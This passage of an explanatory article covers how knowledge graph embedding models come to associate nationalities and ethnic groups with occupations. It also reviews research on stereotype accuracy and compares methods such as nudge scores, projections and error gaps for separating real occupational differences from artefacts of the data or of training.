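# Nationality and ethnicity stereotypes in learned entity representations, and how to tell them from real occupational differences

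## How models represent people, nationalities and occupations

Many machine-learning systems that work with facts store each person, country, ethnic group and occupation as a list of numbers, called a vector. The systems learn these numbers from data, and they can also pick up links between social groups and jobs. For example, the numbers for "engineer" may fit people of one nationality better than people of another. Only some of these links match real differences in who does which work. *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of such links in vectors made from knowledge graphs, and it covered gender, religion, ethnicity and nationality. In *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), Kraft and Usbeck found only 18 papers on social bias in knowledge graphs. Kraft said in an AIhub interview, *The lifecycle of "facts"* (2022), that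 most of them dealt with gender and few with ethnicity or nationality.

### Facts as triples

A knowledge graph is a database that holds facts as triples. Each triple consists of a first entity (the head), a relation, and a second entity (the tail). Take an invented person, Mira Tolan, a Canadian economist of Armenian descent. A knowledge graph could hold three facts about her:

- (Mira Tolan, country of citizenship, Canada)
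- (Mira Tolan, ethnic group, Armenians)
- (Mira Tolan, occupation, economist)

Canada also appears in the triples of every other Canadian in the database, and "economist" appears in those of every other economist. These shared entries link the separate facts into a network, which is why it is called a graph.

Most of the evidence on nationality and ethnicity comes from two such graphs, Wikidata and Freebase. Volunteers and automated programs edit Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation has hosted since 2012. Metaweb launched Freebase in 2007, and Google bought the company in 2010. *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues, 2016) reports that Freebase held more than 3 billion facts about almost 50 million entities when Google closed it to edits in March 2015. The last copy remains available for research on Google's *Data Dumps* page, where Google calls the data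 outdated, so a model trained on Freebase today learns from records that are more than a decade old.

Wikidata also differs from Freebase in treating its statements as claims, which ideally have sources and may contradict each other. Freebase usually stored no sources. When Wikidata's editors reviewed its quality, they found, among other things, that it classed the city of Boston as a person.

All large graphs have missing links. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) cites DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, in which 58% of scientists had no link to their field of expertise in 2015. Link prediction is the task of filling in such links automatically. Given an incomplete triple such as (Mira Tolan, occupation, ?), a model ranks every entity in the graph by how well it would complete the triple. Vector models are now the main method for link prediction.

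### From triples to vectors

An entity vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that represents one entity. A score function takes the vectors for a triple's head, relation and tail and returns a single number for how likely the triple is to be true. Training starts with random vectors and adjusts them until the triples in the graph score better than false triples.

The simplest well-known score function belongs to TransE, a model that Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (2013). TransE treats a relation as a step in space. Start at the head, add the relation's vector, and the result should land near the tail:

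head + relation ≈ tail

Real vectors have many dimensions (Bordes and colleagues used 20 or 50, Fisher and colleagues 200), but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Mira's vector is (1, 2) and the vector for the relation "occupation" is (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3). If "economist" is at (4, 4) and "nurse" is at (1, 3), the sum is a distance of 1 from "economist" and 3 from "nurse", so the model scores economist as the more likely occupation.

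Mira's own position is closer to nurse (a distance of 1) than to economist (about 3.6), but this doesn't affect the prediction because the model measures from the point where the step lands. Fisher and colleagues drew a similar picture, with a doctor and a nurse, to explain why the distance between a person and an occupation is a poor guide to what a knowledge graph model has learned.

Training needs false triples as well as true ones, and it makes them by corruption: it takes a true triple and swaps the head or the tail for a random entity. For each pair of a true and a corrupted triple, TransE computes a penalty,

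penalty = max(0, γ + d(true) − d(corrupted))

where d is the distance by which a triple misses its tail and γ is a margin fixed in advance. With γ = 1, the true triple for Mira misses by 1 and the corrupted triple with "nurse" misses by 3. The sum 1 + 1 − 3 is negative, so the penalty is zero and nothing moves. If the corrupted triple had instead named "translator", lying at (5.5, 3), it would have missed by only 1.5. The penalty would be 0.5, and training would shift the vectors a little to pull economist closer to the landing point and push translator away. The procedure repeats this over the whole graph many times. Some corrupted triples will be true by accident, since Mira may well translate books on the side without the graph recording it.

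This method can tie a group to an occupation, even though nothing in it refers to groups, because Mira has only one vector for all her triples. Let the relation "ethnic group" be the step (−2, 1) and let "Armenians" lie at (−1, 3). Anyone whose ethnic group is Armenian then fits best at (1, 2), where Mira is, and the occupation step leads from there to a point within 1 of economist. If a second ethnic group lies at (−1, −1), its members fit best at (1, −2), and the occupation step takes them to (4, −1), which is 5 away from economist. A new person whose ethnic group is the only recorded fact would therefore get a good score for economist if they were Armenian and a poor score if they belonged to the second group. In a trained model the effect is weaker and spread over many dimensions, because each person's vector is a compromise between all the facts recorded about that person.

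### How far the predictions can be trusted

TransE often makes plausible predictions, but many are wrong. On a Freebase sample with 14,951 entities, Bordes and colleagues found that the model ranked the correct entity in its top ten for 47.1% of test questions. For the birthplace of the rapper Lil Wayne, it ranked New Orleans, Atlanta and Austin highest, with Toronto and Wellington further down. The model bases these predictions on patterns in its training data, which can include where other people come from.

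TransE's single landing point is a problem when a question has several right answers. If Mira is both an economist and a novelist, one point has to lie near both occupations. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026), a review from a different field, lists this as a standard weakness of TransE. The weakness also appears in the original tests. The correct tail ranked in the top ten 66.7% of the time for relations where each head normally has one tail, shared by many heads, such as place of birth. It did so 50.0% of the time for relations with several values on both sides, such as occupation.

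Later models replace the step with other operations. RotatE uses a rotation. ComplEx multiplies the head, relation and tail vectors, which are made of complex numbers, coordinate by coordinate, then adds up the products and keeps the real part. TransE itself has variants. Fisher and colleagues kept the step but scored the landing point by its dot product with the tail, where a higher number means a better fit. In the example above, economist would score 4 × 4 + 3 × 4 = 28 and nurse 4 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 13. The ranking is the same here, but scores from different formulas are not on a common scale.

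Chance also affects what a model learns, because the starting numbers and the corrupted triples are random. Méroué and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly, changing only the random seed. Two runs of RotatE on a Freebase sample shared on average 4.3 of their top ten predictions, although their overall accuracy was almost identical. Two runs of TransE shared nearly eight. A link between a group and an occupation that appears in a single training run could therefore be partly an accident of that run, though less so with TransE than with most of its successors.

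### How the graphs record nationality and ethnicity

Wikidata describes where a person comes from with separate properties (its word for relations) for citizenship, ethnic group and place of birth, which need not agree. For example, someone born in Beirut might hold both Lebanese and Canadian citizenship and have Armenian listed as their ethnic group.

Wikidata defines *country of citizenship (P27)* as "a country that recognizes the subject as its citizen" and gives "nationality" as another name for the property. It also lists "(cultural) nationality" and "race" among the other names for *ethnic group (P172)*. Readers of a study of nationality in Wikidata should therefore check which property the researchers used.

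Wikidata editors deliberately require strong evidence for a person's ethnic group. The property's page calls for a "VERY high standard of proof", which for a real person generally means the person's own claim or wide agreement among scholars. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, downloaded the records of 6,505,428 people on 6 August 2026 and found an ethnic group for 78,065 of them (1.20%). Citizenship was recorded for 38.26%, and 63.86% had no recorded place of birth. People with a recorded citizenship had about two citizenship statements each.

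Missing values contribute nothing to training, so a model's direct evidence about ethnic groups and occupations comes from roughly one person in eighty. Values are also missing more often for some groups than for others. A person with two citizenships affects TransE in the same way as a person with two occupations, because adding the citizenship vector to the person's vector gives a single point that has to be close to both countries' vectors.

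Ethnic labels need interpretation, so two researchers who start from the same graph can end up with different groups. Wikidata has no property for race alone, so Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter (2021), in *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata*, sorted the 50 most frequent ethnic groups by hand into seven racial categories. *A Novel Method for Analysing Racial Bias* (2023) likewise merged Italian American, Irish American and similar labels into "White American". It then had to add labels for some well-known people whose ethnic group was missing, which happened more often with White Americans.

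Freebase has a "nationality" relation, which is looser than Wikidata's citizenship relation and does not always match it. In the Freebase sample used in *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (Keidar, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), the two most common nationality values were the United States and England, but England has no citizenship of its own.

### Where the vectors are used

Entity vectors were first used to complete graphs, and a completed graph may then support other services. *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (2026) lists search, question answering and recommendation among these services, and Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) add chatbots and language models in *Diversity matters*. The method is now used well beyond encyclopedic facts. For example, TransE-style score functions also appear in *Entity Representation Learning Through Onsite-Offsite Graph for Pinterest Ads* (2025).

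Suppose that Mira's occupation is missing from the graph, and that the vectors tie "economist" only weakly to her ethnic group. If an operator adds the top-ranked prediction automatically, the graph may list the wrong occupation for her, and a service that looks for economists to interview or invite will miss her. If an editor submits the correct occupation instead, an automatic fact check could still reject it. Fisher and colleagues describe this risk for gender, where a system that scores new facts before accepting them would be less likely to accept that a woman is a politician than that a man is. If Mira's occupation were rejected in the same way, the next model would train on a graph with one fewer economist from her group.

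Skew in entity vectors could also spread through language models. A model that relies only on word statistics can produce "Barack Obama's wife Hillary", an example from the AIhub interview, and developers can correct the error by supplying the right knowledge-graph triple. Some developers supply entity vectors for a similar purpose. Fisher and colleagues warned that any skew in those vectors could then reach every task the language model performs. Knowledge graphs' reputation as a "source of truth" makes this problem worse, because users have less reason to doubt information drawn from them.

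Kraft and Usbeck separate harms of allocation, in which people lose chances or resources, from harms of representation, in which a group appears in a distorted or demeaning way. Mira's missed invitation would be a harm of allocation, and a chatbot that treated economics as the natural trade of one people would cause a harm of representation. Both harms remain possibilities here, because Fisher and colleagues measured the vectors but did not study their use in a working product.

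They did, however, find a case very close to the invented one. When they compared two ethnic groups, Jewish and African American, using TransE vectors trained on Wikidata, "economist" was among the occupations most strongly associated with Jewish. They counted this among the potentially harmful stereotypes in their results. Yet economists might really make up a larger share of one group than of the other. Wikidata's editors might have recorded one group's economists more fully, or labelled their ethnicity more often. The result might rest on a few dozen people, or training might have produced an association that is absent from the recorded facts. The score would look the same in each case, so telling these explanations apart requires further evidence.

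## What separates a stereotype from a real difference

*Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy* (Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, 2018) adopts a 1981 definition of stereotypes as people's beliefs about groups and their individual members. Under this definition, a stereotype can be false or can match a real difference. For example, someone who thinks that economists are more common among Armenian Canadians than among other Canadians holds a stereotype, which is accurate if the figures confirm it.

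A real occupational difference exists between two groups when a larger share of one than of the other holds an occupation. Such a claim makes sense only for a reference population, the people whose actual jobs serve as the standard, at a stated place and time. The date matters because groups and beliefs both change. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, note that Americans stereotyped Jews as religious and uneducated at the start of the twentieth century and as high achievers at the start of the twenty-first.

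The word "stereotype" fits vectors only loosely, because vectors hold no beliefs. An association score measures how strongly a model associates an occupation with one group rather than another, and people call the result a stereotype when it matches a belief they recognise. Fisher and colleagues applied the label to "economist" without comparing the score to the jobs that Jewish and African American people actually have. A more exact term is the residual, the part of an association score that remains after accounting for real occupational proportions. A large residual means that something besides a real difference contributed to the score, but it does not identify what.

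### Where a link can come from

A link between a group and an occupation has five possible sources:

- The workforce may really differ, with a larger share of one group doing the job.
- Selection into the graph may differ. Editors and programs record some groups and some occupations more fully than others. Kraft and Usbeck cite a finding that "researcher" was the most frequent occupation, although only about 2% of people in the United States are researchers.
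- Chance has a large effect when numbers are small. If a graph holds 50 members of a group, one more economist among them raises the group's rate by two percentage points.
- Training may amplify a difference, so that it is larger in the vectors or predictions than in the data.
- Editors and writers may put their own beliefs into the data. In one experiment that Kraft and Usbeck describe, crowd workers gave sharply different answers when asked for the facts on whether Catalonia is part of Spain.

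Beliefs can also enter through software that extracts facts from text. Kraft and Usbeck report a test in which such programs identified relations better from the names alone than from the sentence with the names hidden. A program that works this way could assign someone an occupation because of how their name looks, regardless of what the sentence says.

Several of these sources can act on one link. Suppose that economists are 1.5 times as common in group A as in group B among real workers, and that editors' preference for recording economists over other people is twice as strong for group A as for group B. Economists will then be 3 times as common in group A as in group B within the graph. If training increases this ratio to 3.6 in the model's predictions, the final ratio is 1.5 × 2 × 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, where these factors add up, the real difference accounts for 32% of the link,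 selection for 54% and training for 14%. A link like this is better described by how much each source contributes than by a label of "real" or "biased".

A real occupational difference and editors' selection can also cancel each other out. If economists were twice as common in group A as in group B, but editors were half as likely to include those from group A, the graph would show no difference. A score near zero therefore does not prove that a model represents the two groups correctly.

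### What a ratio leaves out

The figures of 1.5 and 3 above are rate ratios. A rate ratio is the share of group A holding an occupation divided by the share of group B holding it:

rate ratio = (A's members in the occupation ÷ all A's members) ÷ (B's members in the occupation ÷ all B's members)

In an invented workforce, 60 of the 10,000 people in group A are economists, compared with 100 of the 50,000 in group B. The rates are 0.6% and 0.2%, so the rate ratio is 3. The other 9,940 people in group A do something else. Group A's within-occupation share, the fraction of economists who come from group A, is 60 in 160, or 37.5%, so most economists belong to group B. A sentence such as "economists tend to be from group A" could refer to the rate ratio, the rate within group A, or the within-occupation share.

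Psychologists have used a similar ratio to measure stereotypes since 1978, when Clark McCauley and Christopher Stitt introduced the diagnostic ratio. They asked people what percentage of a group had a trait and what percentage of all people had it, and divided the first answer by the second. A result above 1 means the person thinks the trait is more common in the group than among people overall, even if they think few members have it. Researchers can calculate the same ratio from official statistics to see whether the person has overstated the difference.

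The diagnostic ratio compares a group with everyone, including its own members, so it comes out closer to 1 than a rate ratio. In the invented workforce, 160 of the 60,000 people are economists (0.27%), which gives group A a diagnostic ratio of 2.25, compared with a rate ratio of 3. Because group A is a sixth of the workforce, its diagnostic ratio cannot exceed 6. If every economist belonged to group A, the diagnostic ratio would be 6 and the rate ratio would be infinite.

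Bordalo and colleagues built a theory of stereotypes on ratios of this kind. Earlier economic models of "statistical discrimination" assumed that people know the true make-up of each group and judge its members accordingly. These models could not explain why people associate Florida with the elderly or the Irish with red hair, when most Floridians are not old and only about 10% of the Irish have red hair. In the newer theory, people think first of the types that most distinguish a group from a comparison group, and they overestimate how common those types are. It is called a "kernel of truth" model because the distortion starts from a true difference.

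One version of the model gives the believed share of a type t in a group G as

believed share = p(t) × R(t)^θ ÷ the sum of p(s) × R(s)^θ over all types s

Here p(t) is the true share of type t in the group, and R(t) is that share divided by the type's share in the comparison group. The number θ sets how strongly the ratio distorts belief. At θ = 0 the belief is correct, and as θ rises, the believed share of the types with the highest ratios grows.

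Florida is the paper's main example. The table below shows the population shares Bordalo and colleagues took from the 2010 census, then the results of their formula for two illustrative values of θ.

| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Believed share, θ = 1 | Believed share, θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 23.5% |
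| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 25.5% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | 36.0% |

People over 65 are the smallest of the four age groups in Florida, but they have the highest ratio. With θ = 3, they become the largest group in the believed population, at about twice their true share. Red hair is a more extreme case. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which tests the same theory on language models, puts the frequency of red hair in the world population below 2%. Red hair is therefore more than five times as common among the Irish as in the world population, although nine in ten Irish people do not have it.

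The model applies directly to occupations, which Bordalo and colleagues give as an example of a set of types. They prove that if two groups rank all types in the same order of frequency but in different proportions, then at least one group's most distinctive type is not its most common. Suppose that shop work is the most common job in two ethnic groups. The ratio of its share in one group to its share in the other cannot be the highest of any job in both directions, so at least one group's most distinctive occupation will be a less common job.

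A group's most distinctive job also depends on which group it is compared with. In a laboratory experiment, Bordalo and colleagues showed people the same set of objects next to different comparison sets. Participants' estimates of what the first set contained shifted towards whatever distinguished it from the comparison set. The link between "economist" and Jewish people in Wikidata came from a comparison with African Americans, and a comparison with another group could have ranked a different occupation first.

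### The dispute over accuracy

Psychologists disagree about how often stereotypes match reality. Lee Jussim, the best-known defender of their accuracy, argues that a stereotype need not be false, that researchers can check one against an outside standard, and that most of those checked have turned out fairly accurate. His critics dispute all three claims.

Many older accounts defined stereotypes as inaccurate. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, Jussim objects that researchers have studied almost every kind of group belief as a stereotype, and these beliefs cannot all be false. If they were, the belief that two groups differ and the belief that they do not would both be false. If the word covered only false beliefs, researchers would have to prove each belief false before calling it a stereotype, which they have rarely done.

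This reply works against the older definitions but does not answer a different objection. As Banaji (2002) points out, "many neurosurgeons are men" may well be accurate, and the stereotype appears when someone concludes from it that a particular woman is not or cannot be a neurosurgeon. On this view, the fault lies in applying the belief to a person, so we cannot detect it by checking the group figures.

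The second premise is that accuracy can be measured. Jussim and colleagues describe three steps: record the belief, choose a suitable criterion, and compare the two. They credit McCauley and Stitt with the first study to do all three. Common criteria are government records such as the census, summaries of earlier research on group differences, and questionnaires given to representative samples. Quillette's *Are Stereotypes Accurate* (2016) quotes a doubt from a 2009 textbook about whether this can work: would a stereotype count as accurate if it fit 30% of a group, or 50%, or 75%? The objection is strong against a belief like "the Irish are red-haired", which contains no figure, but much weaker against a belief that 10% of the Irish are red-haired, which a survey could confirm or refute.

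The choice of criterion has reversed the result for nationality stereotypes. Jussim and colleagues report that beliefs about the personalities of different nations are almost completely inaccurate when judged against how people describe themselves in personality tests, but research that judged them against people's behaviour found high accuracy. Results for ethnic groups outside the United States and Canada are also mixed. Danes estimated very accurately how likely members of 70 immigrant groups were to receive public assistance, while beliefs about the values of Finnish ethnic groups had little accuracy.

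The third premise is about the evidence, which consists of more than 50 studies. For race, ethnicity and sex in the United States and Canada, Jussim and colleagues report average correlations with the criteria of at least 0.70 for a sample's mean beliefs and above 0.40 for individuals' beliefs. A correlation measures whether beliefs rise and fall with the facts, but not whether they are too high or too low overall. Someone who believes that three groups contain 10%, 20% and 30% economists, when the true figures are 1%, 2% and 3%, gets a perfect correlation of 1 even though every estimate is ten times too high. Researchers therefore also calculate the gaps between belief and fact. In the same North American studies, Jussim and colleagues found that people understated real differences about as often as they exaggerated them.

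The most useful evidence on occupations covers only gender. *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on Alice Eagly and Judith Hall's review of 57 studies. Participants correctly identified which sex scored higher or was more numerous in about 85% of 673 comparisons. They tended to exaggerate differences in personality and social attitudes, but to underestimate differences in who does which job. The kernel-of-truth model predicts exaggeration, so the result for jobs counts against treating it as a general law. The paper presenting the model tests it on American political beliefs, where exaggeration is well documented, and acknowledges that the evidence on race and gender is divided. It quotes a 2004 summary of the field: "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate".

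Bian and Cimpian object that these studies measure the wrong kind of belief. They distinguish statistical beliefs, which are about a proportion, from generic beliefs, which are about a category as a whole. Most people accept that "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do, and few accept that "books are paperbacks", although most books are. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, then showing that people can estimate percentages does not show that their stereotypes are accurate. They also cite an experiment on what people expect of a group member they have not met. Participants' agreement with the generic statement predicted these expectations better than their percentage estimates did, with an effect 53% larger.

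Jussim replies that Bian and Cimpian give no figures for how many stereotypes are generic. He also points out that a generic statement need not mean "all". He would agree that Alaska is cold, for example, while knowing that Juneau has warm days. He considers it a fallacy to infer from a mental process that beliefs are inaccurate, without comparing them to facts. He is right that the mosquito example alone is not evidence about beliefs about people. But in his reply he does not discuss the experiment on expectations, which suggests that people can know the correct percentage and still be guided by something else.

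An association score is more like the generic statement "Armenians are economists" than the statistic "0.6% of Armenians are economists". It has a direction and a strength, but no percentage to check against a census. To judge its accuracy, researchers have to convert it into a predicted share or compare a whole ranking of occupations with real figures.

### Three hard cases

Some occupations belong to a group by definition. "Rabbi" had the second-highest score in Fisher and colleagues' comparison of Jewish with African American people in Wikidata. A rabbi is a Jewish religious leader, so nobody would treat the link as an error or expect a fair model to remove it. The match is still imperfect because the job is defined by religion, while the labels record ethnicity. Wikidata had 71 rabbis labelled Jewish and 5 labelled African American, and a person can have both labels. When Fisher and colleagues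 compared religions instead, the match was exact, with 26,860 Catholic priests whose religion was Catholic and none whose religion was Islam.

The definition explains why the link exists but does not determine its strength. The only occupation that scored above rabbi was "opinion journalist", a job open to anyone, so a high score does not show that a job is tied to a group by definition. Someone has to identify those jobs by hand. Fisher and colleagues declined to draw up a fixed list, arguing that the choice depends on the application. Most rules of this kind also hold in only one direction. Nearly all rabbis are Jewish, but only 71 of the 1,588 people labelled Jewish in the graph were rabbis.

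A citizenship rule creates a similar but looser tie. "Life peer", the title of a person appointed for life to Britain's House of Lords, ranked fourth among the occupations that leaned towards the United Kingdom rather than the United States. Members must be British, Irish or Commonwealth citizens, which rules out most Americans but not those who also hold one of these citizenships. The published table lists 1 life peer for the United Kingdom and 37 for the United States. It also lists 195 British rugby union players and 2,554 American ones, so the column headings are almost certainly swapped in these rows. Swapping them back gives 37 British life peers and 1 American, who could be a dual citizen, so the entry need not be a mistake.

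The gap for "barrister", next on the same list, is partly a difference in vocabulary. American lawyers also argue cases in court, but their legal system does not use that title, so the gap would shrink if the graph grouped all lawyers together. An occupation's name can also suggest the wrong nationality. "Canadian football player" ranked third among the occupations leaning towards the United States because "Canadian" describes the sport, which many Americans play, rather than the player.

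The hardest case is a real difference caused by past exclusion. Suppose a country barred group B from practising law until thirty years ago. Among workers over 50, 2% of group A and 0.1% of group B are lawyers. Among younger workers, 1% of each group are lawyers. If each age band makes up half of each group's workforce, the overall rates are 1.5% and 0.55%, a rate ratio of 2.7. A census would confirm this ratio, and a model that reproduced it would have no residual. The model would still be wrong about a 30-year-old from group B, who is as likely to be a lawyer as a 30-year-old from group A.

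Kraft and Usbeck use presidents of the United States as an example. A graph in which all of them are men is factually correct, but a model that infers from it that a woman cannot become president contradicts American law. They conclude that a factual graph can still be a poor basis for predictions, and they would prefer one that supports inferences about the world as it should be. How to use an association is a choice, and people who agree on every figure can still disagree about it.

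The record also does not show how a difference arose. *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes a cross-national study that found women were more strongly stereotyped as caring in countries where they were more concentrated in fields such as teaching. The researchers conclude that stereotypes follow the roles people observe, but this does not explain why women hold those roles. People often infer a cause anyway. Bian and Cimpian cite evidence that listeners take generic statements to describe something inherent in a group, so "group B are not lawyers" can suggest that the group lacks talent even if a law barred its members from the profession.

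Such beliefs can also help create the differences they describe. Bordalo and colleagues cite 1973 work by the economist Kenneth Arrow, in which employers' use of group averages can change the groups themselves. If members of group B expect law firms to turn them away, fewer of them will train as lawyers, and the next census will support the firms' belief.

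## How an association is measured in entity vectors

The simplest way to test for a link between a group and an occupation is to measure how close their vectors are. Researchers who study word vectors usually use the cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The best-known method, the Word Embedding Association Test, checks whether a word such as "engineer" has a higher cosine with one set of words, such as male terms, than with another. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings* that this approach suits most word models because their training places similar words close together.

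### Why the cosine can mislead

As the Mira Tolan example showed, a knowledge graph model predicts from the point where the occupation step lands, not from how close the entities' vectors are. The same vectors can be used to compare groups. Economist is at (4, 4), nurse at (1, 3), Armenians at (−1, 3) and the second ethnic group at (−1, −1). The occupation step takes an Armenian newcomer with no other recorded facts to (4, 3), and one from the second group to (4, −1). The scores below are dot products, as in Fisher and colleagues' version of TransE.

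| | Cosine with Armenians | Cosine with second group | Difference | Score for Armenian newcomer | Score for newcomer from second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 0.45 | −1.00 | 1.45 | 28 | 12 | 16 |
| Nurse | 0.80 | −0.89 | 1.69 | 13 | 1 | 12 |

Nurse is more strongly associated with being Armenian than economist is when the association is measured by cosine. In the model's predictions, however, being Armenian raises the score for economist more than the score for nurse. The two methods may well agree in a trained model, but they are not guaranteed to.

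### Nudging a person towards a group

Fisher and colleagues wanted a measure based on the model's own predictions. They first compared the occupation scores of individual people, such as Barack and Michelle Obama, but the results depended mostly on which people they chose. Averaging over many pairs would not have solved the problem. Nearly all recorded military commanders are men, so the average man would score higher for that job simply because the model gives people high scores for occupations they really have.

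They therefore changed one person's vector instead of comparing two people:

1. Take a person's trained vector and calculate how much better group A fits the person than group B does.
2. Move the vector a small step in the direction that increases this margin fastest.
3. Recalculate the person's score for every occupation and record the changes.
4. Repeat for every person in the graph and average the changes for each occupation.

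The average change is the occupation's nudge score. A positive score means the occupation fits people better when their vectors are made "more A". The procedure doesn't change the trained model, so it can be applied to vectors that someone else has trained.

With dot-product TransE, a few lines of algebra show what the nudge score contains. Let s be the person's vector, g the relation "ethnic group", p the relation "occupation", o the occupation and α the step size. The margin between the two groups is

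(s + g) · A − (s + g) · B = (s + g) · (A − B)

This margin grows fastest when s moves in the direction A − B, so the nudged vector is s + α(A − B). The change in the occupation's score is then

(s + α(A − B) + p) · o − (s + p) · o = α(A − B) · o

The result does not depend on the person or on either relation. With a step size of 0.01, the nudge towards Armenians moves Mira from (1, 2) to (1, 2.04). Her score for economist rises by 0.16 and her score for nurse by 0.12, and anyone else's scores would rise by the same amounts. Fisher and colleagues averaged over all the people in Wikidata, but for these vectors a single person would have given the same answer. Doubling the step doubles every change in score but leaves the ranking the same, so their remark that the result for TransE does not depend on the step size is true only of the ranking.

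The same reasoning holds for any score that is linear in the person's vector, meaning that a given shift in the vector changes the score by the same amount wherever the person started. ComplEx also has this property, but its relation vectors do not cancel, so its nudge score depends on how the two relations transform the difference between the groups.

This result affects how to read a study of gender by Das and colleagues, who trained one set of vectors on people from 13 countries and regions, then calculated nudge scores separately for each place. When the vectors come from one training run, a linear score gives an occupation the same value in India as in Germany. With ComplEx, the lists of the most male-leaning and most female-leaning occupations still differed a lot from place to place. Das and colleagues attributed this to society and culture, but the differences can only come from which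 occupations were eligible for each list. They kept only occupations with at least one man and one woman in that place, and their data contained 1,886 occupations for the United States and 100 for Kenya.

### Projecting the occupation onto a group difference

Bourli (2021), in *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, a thesis supervised by Evaggelia Pitoura, describes a measure that needs no people at all. It subtracts one group's vector from the other's to get a "bias direction", then measures how far the occupation's vector extends along it:

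projection = |o · (A − B)| ÷ length of (A − B)

The division rescales all occupations equally, so it does not affect their order. In the example, A − B is (0, 4), which gives 16 ÷ 4 = 4 for economist and 12 ÷ 4 = 3 for nurse.

In dot-product TransE, the numerator is the nudge score without its step size and sign, so the two measures differ only in scale and sign. Bourli recovers the sign by checking which group's vector has the higher cosine with the occupation. This sign matches the nudge score's if the two group vectors are equally long, but it may not otherwise.

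The match also narrows Fisher and colleagues' objection that closeness ignores the relation, because the relations cancel out of the nudge score in their own TransE model. The score then compares the occupation with the two groups using dot products instead of cosines. This difference matters because dot products keep the vectors' lengths, which the model also uses in its predictions.

Bourli presents the projection as the faster method because it does not require a calculation for every person. She also found that it correlated more strongly with an occupation's popularity than the nudge score did. For occupations leaning towards German rather than African American people, the correlation with popularity was 0.36 for the projection and −0.17 for the nudge score. The two measures could differ because her version of TransE used a distance rather than a dot product.

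### What changes when the score is a distance

Many versions of TransE score a triple by the squared distance between the landing point and the tail, with a minus sign so that higher is better. The nudge still has the direction A − B, though the step is now twice as long. The change in the occupation's score becomes

4α(A − B) · (o − s − p) − 4α² × (length of A − B)²

The change in score now depends on the person's vector s. Nudging Mira towards Armenians raises her score for economist by 0.154 and lowers her score for nurse by 0.006. For the newcomer from the second group, at (4, −1), the scores for economist and nurse rise by 0.794 and 0.634. The measured association between nurse and Armenians is therefore negative for Mira and positive for the newcomer.

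The gap between the two occupations is still 0.16 for both people. Subtracting one occupation's change from another's removes s again, leaving 4α(A − B) · (o₁ − o₂). The ranking of occupations is therefore the same for every person and matches the ranking from the signed projection, though the zero point differs. This holds if the average for every occupation covers the same people. If each average covers only the people who hold that occupation, the ranking can change.

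Zero is not a reliable neutral point with a linear score either. Keidar and colleagues calculated nudge scores for England against the United States on a Freebase sample. With ComplEx, every profession they scored was below zero, and so leaned towards England. The highest score was −0.0012, for production sound mixer and make-up artist. This does not mean that Americans are underrepresented in all of these professions, but the order of the professions can still be informative.

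With an unsquared distance, the ranking can vary from person to person, because the effect of a nudge depends on the direction from that person's landing point to the occupation. The choice of model can also change the results. Das and colleagues ranked occupations by gender using an unsquared distance for TransE and a dot product for ComplEx. For the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, the two models' top 20 lists had no occupation in common, for men or for women.

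Scores also differ in size between models. Keidar and colleagues found an average nudge score for nationality of 0.724 with TransE and 0.007 with RotatE. Kraft and Usbeck conclude that nudge scores should only be compared within one type of model.

### Comparing prediction errors

Du and colleagues start from people who already have the occupation. For each of them, they calculate the link-prediction error, which is the squared distance between the person's landing point and the occupation. The group measure is the difference between two averages:

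error gap = average error for B's members in the occupation − average error for A's members in the occupation

A positive gap means the model connects the occupation more strongly to members of group A than to members of group B. Du and colleagues measured this gap only for gender, using TransE vectors from a Freebase sample. With men as group A, the gap was 0.0865 for soldier, 0.0626 for engineer, 0.0146 for singer and −0.0977 for nurse.

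The error gap may seem to control for real differences, since it compares engineers only with other engineers. A simplified case shows why it does not. Place all of group A's economists at landing point 0 on a line and all of group B's at 1, and assume that training puts "economist" at the average of these points. If a share q of economists belongs to group A, the occupation ends up at 1 − q. The squared error is (1 − q)² for group A and q² for group B, so the gap is

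q² − (1 − q)² = 2q − 1

The gap depends on the within-occupation share. In the invented workforce used earlier, group A supplied 60 of the 160 economists, so q is 0.375 and the gap is −0.25. The occupation would lean towards group B, even though a member of group A is three times as likely to be an economist as a member of group B.

The relationship is less exact in real training, but an experiment by Du and colleagues also suggests that the gap depends partly on the proportions of men and women in an occupation. They added artificial people of the less common gender to an occupation and retrained the vectors. The gap fell from 0.0216 to 0.0022 for physicist and from 0.0730 to 0.0432 for architect, but hardly changed for nurse. Other factors must also matter, since animator leaned female (−0.0170) although the graph held 1,342 male animators and only 235 female ones.

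Multiplying out the squared distances makes the reason clearer. The error gap also contains a projection, but onto the difference between the average male and the average female holder of the occupation. If male and female animators differ in where they were born, when they lived or which films they worked on, those differences affect the gap too.

*Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (2025) removes some occupation triples before training, then tests whether a classifier can recover them from the vectors and compares the results by gender and by age. Because the model has not trained on these triples, the test is closer to how link prediction works in practice.

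### Changing one fact about one person

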